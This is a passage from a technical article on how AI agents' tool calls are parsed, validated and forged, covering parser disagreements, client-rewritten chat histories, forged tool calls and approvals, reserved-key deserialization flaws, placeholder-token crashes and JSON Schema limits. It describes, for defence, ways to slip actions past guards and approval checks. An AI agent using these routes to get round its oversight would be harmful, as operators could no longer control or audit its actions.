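Providers also disagree about which schemas they will accept. JSON Schema has a keyword, `oneOf`, for a value that must match exactly one of several alternatives. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's strict mode each rejected all 80 requests with a tool that used it, while OpenAI's default mode accepted them. A rejection at least gives the developer an error, so they can change the schema.

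To see how common such features are, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools from 106 MCP servers: the 100 most-used in the public Smithery registry and six official reference servers. Removing duplicates left 4,693 distinct schemas. Of these, 558 (11.9%), across 64 servers, gave different arguments or verdicts depending on which component handled them.

For 541 of the 558 schemas, the arguments that reach the tool depend on whether some component fills in default values. For the other 17, validators disagreed on whether the schema itself was valid. Validators can disagree because JSON Schema has several versions that define a few keywords differently, and only 0.2% of the tools specify which version they use. The current version of MCP assigns a default JSON Schema version to schemas that don't specify one, which should help once every library follows that rule.

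The survey shows only where results could differ. A difference appears only if the model omits the field and one component fills it in while another doesn't. The sample also favors popular servers from one registry, so the rate may be different for private tools.

Calls can also change on their way to the tool, even if every parser interprets the same bytes the same way. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 calls from production sessions in which an agent ran a command on a computer. The Bash tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Backslashes are especially likely to change because several layers of software use them to mark special characters, and each layer may remove one. In 80.7% of the calls whose backslashes changed, the wrong action ran without any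 reported error.

These errors are easy to mistake for the model's, because the agent's record shows the failed command and the model that wrote it, but not the steps in between. The path from model to program caused more than half of the production failures, yet judgments based on such records attributed 95.1% of them to the model. A developer who trusts those judgments will try to improve the prompt or switch models, which won't fix the fault.

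### Why does repairing one parser move the disagreement?

No one can tell whether two programs read a message the same way by testing only one of them. If a call passes through six programs, they form 15 pairs, and a change to one program affects five of those pairs. The change may make some pairs agree and others disagree.

Suppose a guard and an executor both use Go's old JSON package. Both ignore letter case in key names and keep the last matching key, so they read every message the same way. The executor's developers then switch to the new package, which follows the standard more closely and distinguishes case. The guard still ignores case, so the two programs now read some messages differently. Neither team has introduced a bug, and each team's tests still pass.

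The MCP Go SDK's history is a milder example. Its first fix made the SDK handle letter case more like the TypeScript and Python libraries, but a flaw in the new parser then made it read another kind of name differently than they do. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz write that each fix removed one difference between two readings and left the others in place.

Fixes that reject ambiguous input are less likely to shift the problem elsewhere than fixes that choose a different reading. If a parser rejects a message with a repeated name, it can't return the wrong copy, whatever the other programs on the path do. The worst result is a failed call, which a model can often correct. Go's new package, when also set to reject unknown names, rejected all 22 of the repeated and disguised keys. That setting matters because by default the package accepts `unit` and `Unit` together as two different names.

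Even a strict parser can't fix a filter that searches the raw text, or make two programs agree on default values. Adding a strict check in front and then forwarding the original bytes to a looser parser doesn't help either, because the looser parser still applies its own rules to any message that passes. In the defense tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, the only design that held up was one that parses each call just once.

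### When is a disagreement harmless?

Most disagreements have no effect. Two programs may differ on a repeated comment field that neither uses for a decision, or on integers above 2^53 when they only handle counts below a hundred. An earlier program on the path may also have parsed the message and rewritten it with one copy of each name, so that every later program reads the same thing. And if the guard and the executor share a parser, they read the message the same way, even if that reading is badly flawed.

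When a decision depends on a field that the guard and executor read differently, the guard can approve one action while the executor runs another. The audit log may not help, because it usually records the guard's reading. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz suggest also logging what the executor received so that an investigator can compare the two, though this reveals the problem only after the action has happened.

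A harmless disagreement between parsers can become a security problem even if neither parser changes. The `unit` field doesn't affect security today. But if the weather service starts charging more for one unit and an operator adds a rule to block it, the disagreement becomes a way around that rule. The operator is unlikely to know how the server's JSON library treats repeated names. Developers who reject ambiguous messages from the start don't need to predict which fields will matter later.

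## Who decides what counts as a role, a tool result or an image?

Every program on the path can parse a message the same way and still misidentify its source. A `tool_result` block doesn't prove that a tool ran, and the role `assistant` doesn't prove that a model wrote the message. A forged message can be valid JSON with no forbidden strings, so it can pass both a filter and a strict parser. The fault is in letting an outsider set the fields that later programs rely on.

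### A history the client can rewrite

Many chat applications store nothing on the server between requests. The user's browser keeps the conversation and sends all of it with each new question. In AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, Vercel calls this the standard pattern for its TypeScript library and warns that the history is therefore "client-controlled input." AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to chat windows, has the same design. According to Pydantic's *UI Event Streams*, a guide to a Python agent framework, the caller controls every assistant message, tool call, tool result and file link in such a history. An AG-UI client can also declare its own tools, and the model receives their names, descriptions and schemas unchanged.

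In the weather lookup, the tool reported 15 degrees in Paris. If the client changes this to 35 before sending the history back, the model will answer the next question as if the tool had reported 35, because the chat template puts the same markers around the altered result as around the real one.

In a plain chat, people who edit their own history mostly affect only their own conversation. The risk is much greater when the server uses its own permissions to act on that history, by running tools, opening files or accepting an earlier approval without checking it again. According to Microsoft's *Security considerations*, a malicious client with direct access to an AG-UI agent could cause data leaks and unauthorized actions.

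Pydantic's developers point out that a web page open in another tab can post to the agent with the user's login cookie, so a login check doesn't prove that the user meant to send the request. Partly for this reason, Pydantic's adapters (the code that converts a browser's messages into the framework's own) accept only requests with a JSON content type. A browser needs the server's permission to send such a request from another site.

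The system role is the easiest to protect. Before version 6.0.170, Vercel's AI SDK silently accepted system messages in the caller's message list, according to the security firm Aikido. If an application forwarded its users' lists unchanged, those users could override the developer's instructions. A pre-release of version 7 rejects system messages unless the developer allows them, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.0-canary.149*. Pydantic deletes the client's system prompts and inserts the agent's own.

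That deletion is more reliable than most stripping because the software compares one parsed field with a known value instead of searching text, and an honest client doesn't need to send a system prompt. The same rule can't cover assistant messages and tool results, because an honest client that stores the conversation history has to send them back.

### Calls that no model made

Several frameworks ran tool calls that they found in message history sent by the client. In Vercel's AI SDK, a client could forge an assistant message containing a tool call that a person had supposedly approved. The server then ran the tool with the client's arguments, without checking that they matched the schema or that the tool needed approval. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202* reproduces Vercel's note on the fix, which added both checks.

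Google, Pydantic and AWS disclosed related flaws within a week of each other in the summer of 2026. Google's Agent Development Kit accepted forged confirmations of tool calls, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026). The framework did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

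The AWS flaw affected a service that runs agents on the Amazon Bedrock platform. If the final message in a request contained a tool call, the service could run the named tool without calling the model or applying the security controls attached to the model's turn. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), only logged-in callers could exploit the flaw, and they could run only tools that the operator had already configured. AWS now rejects tool calls in the final message of a caller's request.

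Pydantic already had a defense, but it failed in much the same way as a filter that removes AB from AABB and leaves AB. Its adapters strip unresolved tool calls from the end of a client's history so that the agent won't run a call its model never made. But the code identified the last message before it cleaned the list. If cleaning emptied that message, the adapter dropped it, the previous message became the last one, and the agent could run a tool call there that the adapter had never inspected. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026), this path didn't run tools that required approval. It mattered most to applications that do their checks when they call the model, because a forged call skips that step.

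### Keeping the record on the server

It is more reliable for the server to keep its own history. In the AI SDK's *Chatbot Message Persistence*, Vercel shows how a browser can send only the newest message and the chat's ID. The server then loads the earlier messages, appends the new one and validates the combined list. Vercel presents this mainly as a way to send less data, but it also means the server doesn't rely on the client's copy of the earlier turns.

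This works only if the stored history is genuine. Another sample in the same guide accepts the whole message list from the browser and saves it once the model has replied, so the server's record contains whatever the client sent. Pydantic's developers warn about a similar problem. Their framework skips its usual cleaning for any history that a developer passes in through the `message_history` parameter, on the assumption that it came from the server's storage.

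The chat ID also needs checking. Vercel's sample accepts only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, then confirms that the resulting file is in the right folder. The guide leaves out authorization, so developers have to add that check themselves, because a well-formed ID can still belong to somebody else's chat.

That leaves the newest message, which caused the problem in the AWS case. Microsoft recommends putting a trusted server in front of the agent to accept limited input from the user, such as text and basic preferences, and build the protocol's messages itself. The server includes only messages with the role `user` and decides which tools are available. The client never sets a role, and the server can assign `user` correctly based on the connection the text arrived on.

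When a developer changes a tool, stored messages may no longer fit the new schema. Vercel's sample code handles this by logging the error and starting again with an empty history, which is safe but loses the earlier conversation.

### An approval the client has to carry

Vercel's AI SDK can sign approval requests for applications that can't easily store conversations, or where a person's decision has to pass through the browser anyway. When the server asks a person to approve a tool call, it uses a secret key to compute a short code, called an HMAC, from the tool's name, the call's ID and the arguments. Nobody can feasibly compute this code without the key. The client returns the code with the person's answer. The server checks the code and rejects the approval if the name, ID or arguments have changed.

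In one of Vercel's examples, a payment tool's policy requires a person to approve any payment above 1,000. If the client sends back an approval for a payment of 2,000, a server without a key can check that the amount is a number and the recipient is text. It can also reapply the policy, but this only confirms that a person must approve. Vercel concedes that a made-up approval passes both checks. A server with a key would reject it because it lacks a valid code.

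A valid code proves that the server asked about exactly this payment. The "yes" still comes from the client, so the code can't show that anyone read the request before agreeing. Vercel therefore blocks the call if the server's policy denies it, even when the code is valid.

Vercel still labels the feature experimental, and approvals don't need signatures unless a developer supplies a key. According to AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError*, even a legitimate approval fails if the operator replaces the key between the request and the answer without a period in which both keys are accepted.

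Vercel chose a stricter rule for a component that runs the coding agent OpenCode in a sandbox. After a flaw described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64651*, the component accepts a tool request only if Vercel's own software has observed the model making that call with the same name and input. Each authorization expires quickly and works once. Permission then depends on an event that trusted software observed, which is better evidence than a message reporting it.

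### What do matching IDs prove?

Providers enforce some rules about the order of messages. In Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a guide to a feature of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic states where an operator may add a system message after the conversation has begun:

- It can't be the first message, and two system messages can't stand in a row.
- It must follow a user message, which may be one that carries tool results.
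- It must come last in the list or just before an assistant message.
- It can't stand between a tool call and the result that answers it.

Anthropic also allows a system message after an assistant message that ends with a server tool. Leaving that case out, and assuming that user and assistant messages alternate, the rules amount to a small grammar:

```text
request  = question [system] { exchange }
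exchange = answer question [system]
         | calls results [system]
```

Square brackets mark an optional part, curly brackets mark a part that may occur any number of times, and a bar separates alternatives. `calls` is an assistant message that contains tool calls, and `results` is the user message that contains their results. The Paris lookup is `question calls results`. The grammar doesn't allow a system message between `calls` and `results`, and Anthropic's server returns an error if a developer puts one there. A machine with fixed memory can check these rules because the grammar has no nesting.

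The IDs need a separate lookup in a table of open calls. Pydantic's *AG-UI* code, for instance, raises an error when the result of a built-in tool refers to a call that isn't in the history. Checks like this catch mistakes such as a gateway losing a call in translation or a developer attaching a result to the wrong call.

A tool call and result with matching IDs don't prove that the tool ran, because whoever writes the history can write both entries and give them the same ID. The shared ID shows only that the entries refer to each other. Vercel's sample code for the AI SDK's *validateUIMessages* unintentionally demonstrates this. It contains a handwritten conversation that includes a finished weather call with the output "Weather in San Francisco: sunny." The validator checks the message against the tool's schema, but nothing in the sample runs the tool.

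A long random ID doesn't help unless the server keeps a record of the IDs it issued. To find out whether a tool ran, a program has to check the executor's records or verify something only the executor could have produced.

A developer's own code can also put the wrong text in a position the grammar allows. Anthropic suggests using a system message to relay something the user typed while Claude was busy with tools. It warns developers not to put web pages, retrieved documents or raw tool output there, because Claude treats system content as the operator's instructions. The grammar accepts both kinds of text, and only the program that builds the message can track where the text came from, so that program has to enforce the rule.

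### Saved objects and a reserved key

Agents also save messages and load them later, and saved data can forge structure too. JSON has no dates and none of a framework's own types. A library that saves such things needs a way to mark them. An invented notes program might save a date like this:

```json
{"$date": "2026-05-01"}
```

When the program loads a file, it turns every object of this shape back into a date. If a user makes a table with a column titled `$date` and saves a row that looks just like the line above, the program replaces that row with a date the next time it loads the file. It uses the same key for its own marks and for the user's data, so it can't tell them apart on loading.

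LangChain, a widely used agent framework, had this flaw in two functions that save objects, `dumps` and `dumpd`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key. The two functions did not escape a user's dictionary that contained the same key, so LangChain treated the dictionary as one of its own objects when loading it.

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), the flaw could let an attacker obtain secrets from the server's environment variables, where applications often keep passwords and access keys. The attacker could also make the application create other objects from LangChain's packages, including some that open files or network connections as soon as they are created. GitLab and OSV both rate the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

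An application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only data it had saved itself, because that data might include fields from a model's response that an outsider had influenced. Some LangChain functions also saved and loaded data internally, so a developer might never have done either explicitly.

LangChain's first repair was to escape the reserved key when saving. In the notes program, escaping could work by wrapping the user's row:

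```json
{"$plain": {"$date": "2026-05-01"}}
```

The loader removes the wrapper and treats the keys directly inside it as ordinary data. The saver must also wrap any user data that contains `$plain`, or the problem returns under another name. A correct escape satisfies a simple equation for every value x that the program can save:

load(save(x)) = x

Developers can test this automatically by saving and loading many random values, as long as the values include reserved keys. Code that deletes reserved keys from users' data would fail the test, because the values would come back without them.

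The second repair restricts what LangChain's `load` function will create. It now accepts only types on an allowlist, which by default covers the framework's core package. Applications that save their own classes have to add them to the list. The function also no longer reads secrets from the environment unless a developer asks it to, and it blocks Jinja templates because they can run arbitrary code.

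Escaping removes the cause, since a user's dictionary comes back as a dictionary. But it protects only data saved by a corrected version of the software, not old files or a saved prompt downloaded from a public collection, whose author may have written the reserved key on purpose. The allowlist covers those cases because it applies to everything the loader reads. However, a user's dictionary that describes a permitted type would still turn into an object, so a shorter allowlist gives more protection. Even before the repair, LangChain limited loading to classes in three trusted packages, and the known attacks used only classes from those packages. An application that loads data from strangers needs both repairs.

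Pydantic reserves a key for internal notes that the framework acts on in later runs. When the key appears in a message from a client, the adapter drops it with a warning and recomputes the notes where it needs them. Deletion works here because an honest user loses nothing and the adapter looks for one exact key in one known place.

### Images, files and the labels on them

A content block that carries an image usually includes a label for its type, such as PNG. The sender writes both the label and the bytes, so the two can disagree. If a gateway reads only the label, it may pass along a file that the next program inspects and handles as a different type. PNG files all start with the same eight bytes, so crude mislabeling is easy to detect. A program has to decode the whole file to confirm that it is a valid image, and even a valid image can show written instructions that a model might follow.

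Checking a file doesn't help if the result is applied to a different file. Vercel's *CVE-2025-48985* describes this bug in the company's AI SDK. A message may contain a link that the model provider can open itself, followed by one that the SDK has to download. The SDK kept a list of planned downloads and a list of results, with an empty entry for the first link. When it removed the empty entry, the second file's bytes moved to first place, and the SDK matched them with the first link. Content from an unsupported address could therefore pass as content from a supported one.

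Pydantic's adapter had much the same bug with its last message. Both programs computed a position, deleted something, and kept using the old position. Deleting an entry from a parsed list doesn't join the text on either side into a new forbidden string, which is how text filters fail, but code that identifies the remaining entries by position can still misread them. Vercel's code could have avoided this by keeping each link and its bytes in one record, so that it didn't need positions to match them.

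Links raise a further question, which is whose credentials open them. An image embedded in the message arrives as bytes that the receiver can inspect at once. It makes the message longer, but nobody has to fetch anything. A link makes some other machine fetch the file, perhaps with permissions that the sender lacks, and the file may change between the check and the fetch. Pydantic's default settings for messages from clients give a good idea of the risks:

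| What the client sends | Pydantic's default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A link that starts with `http` or `https` | accepts it | ordinary web address |
| A link to a cloud storage bucket | drops it | the provider would open it with the server's account |
| An order that the server download the link itself | ignores the order | it could make the server fetch an address the client chose |
| A reference to a file uploaded to the provider | drops it | the server would look it up with its own credentials |

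In each rejected case, the client's message is well formed, but the client is asking the server to use authority that the client doesn't have. Developers can relax most of these defaults, though Pydantic advises them to audit their front end first.

### Placeholders without pictures

Before a model processes an image, software converts it into a list of numerical vectors, called embeddings, and special placeholder tokens mark where these belong in the sequence. The inference server, which runs the model, later matches the placeholders with the image data. The two have to correspond, but for a long time some servers didn't check that they did.

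In vLLM, ordinary text could include the placeholders that stand for images, so a message with no attachment could appear to contain one. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), the server then tried to look up the dimensions of the nonexistent image, and the resulting unhandled error crashed the worker process.

*Token Injection*, a talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference, traces such crashes to control tokens and users' text sharing one stream. They reported the problem to ten vendors and projects in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed it, and four open-source projects had not responded. MLX's maintainers replied that it was not a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as users denying service to themselves.

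Meta's answer is reasonable where a failure stops only the sender's own request. But on some of the systems that Ding and colleagues tested, the failure took down the whole engine, which may serve hundreds of people. The evidence is limited to outages. An automated tester they built found no way to read or change other users' conversations, though they tested from outside without studying the code in depth.

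They advise sanitizing special tokens. If that means deleting them from users' text, the lists of forbidden strings will again be incomplete and some users' questions will again be damaged. It is better to let only the server create placeholders, one group for each image block it has accepted, and to encode everything the user typed as plain text. A final comparison of the two counts takes little compute and turns any remaining mismatch into an ordinary error for one user.

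Matching counts are not enough when a client can send embeddings instead of a picture. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* describes a crash in vLLM that happened because the server checked how many dimensions the data had but not how long each one was. A table of 10 by 20 numbers and one of 10 by 30 both have two dimensions, but a model built for the first can't use the second. Until the fix in version 0.11.1, the suggested workarounds were to admit only trusted users or to turn off every input except text. Turning off the other inputs, according to the advisory, defeats the purpose of using a vision model.

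A real image caused another vLLM crash. Some software stores a picture's dimensions as height, width and color channels, and other software puts the channels first. The image processor for one family of models inferred the order from the dimensions themselves. As OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* explains, the dimensions of an unusually small picture fit both orders. The processor used the wrong one, divided the picture into the wrong number of pieces and crashed the server. The program that decoded the picture already had the correct order and could have passed it along in a separate field.

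## What does schema validation guarantee, and what does it let through?

The vLLM server that crashed on embeddings of the wrong length had checked only some of its requirements for the data. A schema gives developers one place to write down all of those requirements. A schema validator checks whether parsed data passes all of a schema's tests. These tests cover only the data's form, so data that passes can still be wrong.

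### Checking the weather call

Here is the weather tool's schema with two additions, a pattern for place names and a last line that forbids any other field:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "location": {"type": "string",
                "pattern": "^[A-Za-z' -]{1,80}$"},
   "unit": {"type": "string",
            "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
 "required": ["location"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
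```

Each keyword in a schema, such as `type` or `required`, is a separate test. According to the *object* page of JSON Schema's reference guide, `properties` tests a listed field only if the field is present, so leaving a field out is valid unless `required` lists it.

| Arguments | Verdict | Deciding keyword |
|---|---|---|
| `{"location": "L'Aquila"}` | valid | |
| `{"unit": "celsius"}` | invalid | `required` |
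| `{"location": 75001}` | invalid | `type` |
| `{"location": "Paris", "unit": "kelvin"}` | invalid | `enum` |
| `{"location": "Paris", "unit": null}` | invalid | `type`, because null is a value and differs from a missing field |
| `{"location": "Paris; Rome"}` | invalid | `pattern` |

The `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the text. Without them, the pattern could match any part of the text, so the place-name test would accept any text that contained at least one permitted character.

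The pattern is also too narrow for real use. It rejects "São Paulo" as well as "San Francisco, CA", which is the format the sample weather tool in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* uses. To define a field well, a developer has to know what people legitimately put in it, which may be why so many schemas only require a `string`.

### One extra field

Suppose the model asks for a three-day forecast, which the tool doesn't offer:

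```json
{"location": "Paris", "days": 3}
```

The schema above makes this call invalid, and the error can name `days` so the model can try again. Without the schema's last line, the call would be valid, because JSON Schema allows undeclared fields by default. A schema that allows them is called open, and one that forbids them is called closed.

Under an open schema, what happens to `days` depends on the tool. If the tool ignores it, the user gets today's weather after asking about the next three days. A misspelled optional field has the same effect. A call with `units` passes validation, and the tool uses its default unit. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an open schema that accepts an object with both of its field names misspelled.

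The danger is greater when a tool passes on every argument it receives. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built one attack in which an undeclared argument ended up in a shell command.

### What the parser has already decided

A schema constrains "a JSON value", in the words of the current draft standard, *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026). If a call gives `unit` twice, first as celsius and then as fahrenheit, most parsers build an object with a single `unit`. The validator finds fahrenheit on the list of allowed values and accepts the call. Closing the schema to undeclared fields doesn't help, because `unit` is declared, and neither does limiting the number of fields, because the parsed object has only two. No schema keyword can detect the repetition, because parsing has already removed it.

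Large numbers have the same problem, because the validator tests whatever number the parser has already rounded.

Validating parsed data has an advantage over filtering raw text because the parser has already decoded any escaped characters, so the `enum` test compares the actual words.

A library that converts text to numbers during validation checks the converted value rather than the text the sender wrote. This is harmless if later programs use the converted value, but if they receive the original text, each has to convert it by its own rules.

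Schema validation doesn't determine whether a missing argument gets its default value. Defaults were the main source of differing arguments in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's survey of deployed schemas. In JSON Schema, `default` is an annotation for other software to use, and a validator doesn't have to fill in the value. If `unit` is optional and defaults to celsius, a call without it is valid whether or not a later program adds celsius.

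### The same schema under two versions

Suppose the weather tool also accepts coordinates, as a list of two numbers:

```json
{"type": "array",
 "prefixItems": [{"type": "number"}, {"type": "number"}],
 "items": false}
```

Under the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, `prefixItems` tests the first two items in the list and `items: false` forbids any more, so the coordinates of Paris, `[48.9, 2.4]`, are valid. The previous version, 2019-09, has no `prefixItems`, so its validators ignore the keyword, apply `items: false` to the whole list, and accept only an empty one.

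JSON Schema's *Moving Toward a Stable Spec* (2025) says that a schema written for the 2019-09 version of the specification "could validate completely differently" under the 2020-12 rules. The project had relied on developers to state the version in each schema, but few tool developers do.

Many validators don't enforce the `format` keyword, as in `"format": "date"`, unless a developer turns checking on. The JSON Schema project plans to make checking the default in its next release because users generally expect it. Even with checking on, results vary. In August 2026, JSON Schema reported on a summer project that compared every `format` value with the standard behind it. The work found errors in real validators and led to 130 merged code changes.

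MCP uses JSON Schema 2020-12 for any schema that doesn't name a version. But Hungerford (2026) reports in *Measuring tool input schema fidelity* that neither the TypeScript nor the Python MCP library faithfully validates inputs against 2020-12 schemas unless a developer adds a suitable validator.

Hungerford also tested whether demanding schemas reach the model intact by giving six of them to 24 models. Moonshot's service refused the list form shown above. Another host, Together, accepted the same schema for the same Moonshot model, which filled it in correctly every time. Google's service accepted a schema with fixed values inside a set of alternatives, but those values apparently never reached the model. When asked to list them, the Gemini models gave the display titles instead. A model's output can therefore fail validation because the model never received the rule.

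These results come from particular hosts at one time, with 20 trials per combination, and the prompts mostly supplied values that already fit the schema. When the prompts were worded more naturally, one small model's success rate on its hardest schema fell from 65% to zero, though most results did not change.

### Text fields and wrong answers

Free-text fields matter most when the text is a command. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, whose `query` field is a plain string, so validation checks that the query is a string but not what it will do to the database.

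von Hippel and Miyazono suggest extending schemas with arbitrary predicates, meaning any test that a developer can program. Such a test could require a query to be read-only. But the schema would then contain general-purpose code, which is harder to analyze and may run for a long time. The small grammar of read queries considered earlier would do the same job with less power.

Schema validation can't establish that a value is right. If the user asked about Paris and the model wrote Rome, the call is still valid. Validation also misses mistakes that depend on facts outside the message, such as a departure date that has already passed, so the tool has to check for those itself.

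### Making the model write valid calls

Model providers can also apply the schema while the model is writing. OpenAI began offering this in August 2024 (OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024)), and Anthropic calls its version strict tool use. Von Hippel and Miyazono trace the approach to Willard and Louf, who had a language model drive a stack machine so that it could write only strings in the machine's language. In Anthropic's version, generation proceeds roughly as follows:

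1. The developer marks a tool as strict and sends its schema.
2. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar and keeps it for later requests.
3. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
4. The software finds the tokens that the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add to 1.
5. It picks a token, moves to the next position in the grammar, and returns to step 3 until the call is complete.

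If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and A is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token's new probability is p(t) divided by the sum of the probabilities of all tokens in A.

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in kelvin, and the model has reached the value of `unit`. For simplicity, treat each unit as one token, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
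| kelvin | 0.90 | 0 |
| celsius | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| fahrenheit | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The finished call is valid and doesn't show that the model was about to write an unsupported unit. An ordinary validator would have rejected kelvin and given the model a reason. Constrained generation avoids a retry here but can hide the error. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it what to write in that case.

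Strict modes close several of the earlier gaps. Both providers require closed schemas, so the model can't add `days`. OpenAI's models write the fields in the schema's order, so they can't add a second `unit`. OpenAI also requires every field to be present. A developer who wants an optional `unit` has to let its value be null and write the tool to interpret null correctly.

The guarantee has exceptions. A refusal can replace the expected output, and a response that reaches its length limit can stop in the middle of an object. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that Claude may also change the capitalization of an `enum` value, and advises developers to ignore case when comparing these values. If only some of the programs on the path ignore case, they will interpret the same call differently.

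Anthropic's grammars also don't support limits on the size of a number or the length of a text. Most of its SDK helpers remove these limits from the schema and add them to the field's description, where the model can read them. This is less risky than most stripping, because a helper that validates responses still checks them against the original schema. The `transform_schema` function only returns the reduced schema, so developers who use it have to check responses against the original themselves.

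A server has to validate tool calls even when the provider offers strict mode, because it can't tell from a call whether a grammar constrained it. Anthropic says strict tool use leaves "no need to validate and retry tool calls," which is fair for most calls as they leave the provider. But a gateway can change a call afterwards, a browser can insert a fake one into the history, and some of an MCP server's clients may not use strict mode. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found in their defense tests that even strict validation was not enough against an attacker who knew about it.

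### How expensive can validation get?

A schema can use `$ref` to refer to parts of itself. Each `$ref` always points to the same part, which keeps validation manageable. If a schema has 50 parts and the data has 200 values, there are at most 50 × 200 = 10,000 different checks of whether a value fits a part, and the validator can store each result.

The 2020-12 version of JSON Schema added a general dynamic reference, `$dynamicRef`, so that one schema can extend another. Its target depends on which schemas the validator passed through to reach it, so the validator can reuse a stored result only for the same combination of targets. If 20 names can each have two targets, there are 2^20 combinations, and the validator may have to do about a million times as many checks.

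Attouche and colleagues proved that this difficulty is inherent. Validation with dynamic references is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to have no efficient general solution. Validation without dynamic references takes polynomial time, but replacing them with ordinary references can make the schema exponentially longer.

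If the schema is fixed and only the data grows, validation takes polynomial time, even with dynamic references. The hardness result holds when the data is fixed and the schema grows. It is therefore of little concern to operators who write their own schemas, but it matters for agents, which load schemas from tool servers that other people run.

Attouche and colleagues say their proof may become relevant in practice in the future. A more immediate problem is that many established validators took exponential time in their experiments, even on the easier schemas. A better implementation could fix that.

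Compiling a schema into a grammar can also be slow. Anthropic says each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. It allows 24 optional fields per request, and 24 full doublings would make a grammar almost 17 million times larger. Anthropic also limits each request to 20 strict tools, rejects recursive schemas, and stops compilation after 180 seconds.

A very simple grammar can stall generation too. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. JSON permits any amount of blank space between its parts, so if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may produce spaces until it reaches its length limit. OpenAI now returns an error if the input doesn't contain the word "JSON".

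One badly handled schema can also disable a whole tool server. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) cites a bug in FastMCP, a popular Python library, in which schemas that used `$ref` without declaring an object type broke every tool on the server.

LangSec advises giving input-handling code no more power than the format needs, but MCP expanded its schema language in July 2026. Input schemas had been limited to `type`, `properties` and `required`, and can now use the whole JSON Schema 2020-12 vocabulary. McBride and Hungerford, who proposed the change, give the example of a tool that accepts either an ID or a name. The three old keywords can't express that choice, so developers had to check it inside the tool, and shotgun parsers begin with input checks placed there.

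The example justifies adding a keyword for alternatives, but not the dynamic references that were added with it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) does forbid software from automatically fetching parts of a schema over the network, because a hostile schema could make it contact internal addresses. It also recommends limits on a schema's depth, its number of parts or the time spent on validation. A time limit is the most dependable of these because it works whichever feature causes the delay.

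In April 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes Internet standards, approved a working group to standardize JSON Schema. According to IETF's *JSON Schema (jsonschema)*, the group may remove features it is confident nobody uses. Dynamic references may stay, since the schema that defines JSON Schema itself relies on them.

### What does closing a schema cost?

MCP requires a good deal of validation, but it doesn't require closed schemas:

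| What the current specification covers | Strength |
|---|---|
| Servers validate all tool inputs | required |
| Clients and servers support version 2020-12 and report an error for versions they don't support | required |
| A server's structured results fit the output schema, if the tool has one | required |
| Clients validate structured results against that schema | recommended |
| A tool without parameters has a closed schema | recommended |
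| A tool with parameters has a closed schema | no rule |

The specification's own weather tool has an open schema. Under the specification's rules for results, a server should also send a structured result as plain text to support older clients, but the output schema covers only the structured copy. A model that reads the text may be reading something no validator checked.

Closing a schema can be harder than adding one line. Suppose the weather tool accepts either a place name or the number of a weather station, much as McBride and Hungerford's lookup tool accepts an ID or a name:

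```json
{"type": "object",
 "oneOf": [
   {"required": ["location"],
    "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}}},
   {"required": ["station"],
    "properties": {"station": {"type": "integer"}}}]}
```

Adding `"additionalProperties": false` at the top level would make every call invalid, because it allows only the fields declared beside it and would reject both `location` and `station`. Setting the newer keyword `unevaluatedProperties` to `false` also allows the fields in whichever alternative matched, so it closes this schema correctly. But older validators that don't support the keyword ignore it, which leaves the schema open without any warning.

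Closed schemas also cause trouble when tools change. Suppose the weather service adds the `days` field. Clients can cache the tool list (for five minutes in the specification's example), so a guard with the old closed schema will reject calls that use `days` until it updates its copy. With an open schema, the guard would approve the field without checking it. If the service later drops `unit`, calls that still include it fail under a closed schema, but under an open one they go through and the user's choice of unit is ignored. For a tool with real effects, a temporary failure is usually better.

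dottxt, a company whose software constrains model output, recommends a compromise: close the top level of the schema and set aside one open object for extras. This is safe as long as no program bases a decision on what the open object contains. MCP's own messages have a similar object, `_meta`, with reserved prefixes to keep different developers' names apart.

Openness can also make a format harder to extend. JSON Schema has always let people add their own keywords to a schema, so any keyword the project introduces might already be used for something else in an existing schema. Its next release will therefore reject unknown keywords unless they begin with `x-`.

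## What do recognizer-first designs do instead?

Validating a call protects an agent only if the program that runs the call reads it the same way as the program that checked it. Recognizer-first designs ensure this by recognizing the whole input once and giving every later program the result instead of the original bytes. The simplest such design for tool calls is the shared parse, which Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested in November 2026.

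### One parse of the weather call

Their design and their advice to developers combine into a short procedure:

1. Wait until the whole call has arrived.
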